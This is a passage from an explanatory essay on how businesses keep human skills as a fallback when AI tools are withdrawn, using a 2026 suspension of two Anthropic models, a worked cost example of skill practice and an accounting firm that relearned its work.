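A supplier can also take a model away while it is still working well. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which ABC News described as the company's latest models in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The government later lifted the restrictions, and access began to return on July 1, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

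Businesses that used these models lost them for almost three weeks with no time to prepare, whereas AccComp's managers had chosen to drop their software. But the episode is a poor test of whether people can work without AI, because Anthropic's other models stayed available and were the obvious fallback. A company that switched to one would have learned whether its systems worked with the substitute, but not what its staff could do without AI.

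A better test would use teams that had no substitute, and compare their speed and number of mistakes before and during the withdrawal. Even then, a slowdown wouldn't prove that anyone had lost a skill, because a programmer who codes by hand as fast as they did three years ago is still slower than one with a good AI tool.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

Some skills aren't worth keeping. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the examples of handwriting after the computer keyboard and changing gears after the automatic transmission. Keeping up an obsolete skill takes time that people could spend learning a useful one. The researchers see a problem when workers remain responsible for a task they no longer understand, as AccComp's accountants did.

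Practice also costs money. If ten planners each spend two hours a week forecasting by hand, at $50 an hour, the company pays $52,000 a year. If it needs the skill once every ten years, practice has to save more than $520,000 in that crisis to be worthwhile. A large supermarket chain could easily afford the expense, but it could be far too much for a small distributor. The savings are hard to estimate in advance because nobody knows how much better the practiced planners would be.

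A person is sometimes the wrong fallback. Bainbridge thought that failures which develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the plant if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. People are also a poor fallback for an online shop that has to check a million orders a day for fraud. A simple rule or an older model can immediately take over all the checks and needs no practice.

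If a supplier withdraws a forecasting model or a software update breaks it, a simpler substitute such as last year's version will probably do nearly as well. But if conditions change, the substitute may fail for the same reason as the model it replaces. When shops close by government order, for example, neither version has been trained on data from a lockdown. Someone then has to know enough about the task to see that the substitute is wrong too.

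Once its accountants had relearned the work, AccComp tried to automate the repetitive parts in the new system. It still expected the accountants to understand the results, and it stopped relying on the team leader to tell them what was right.
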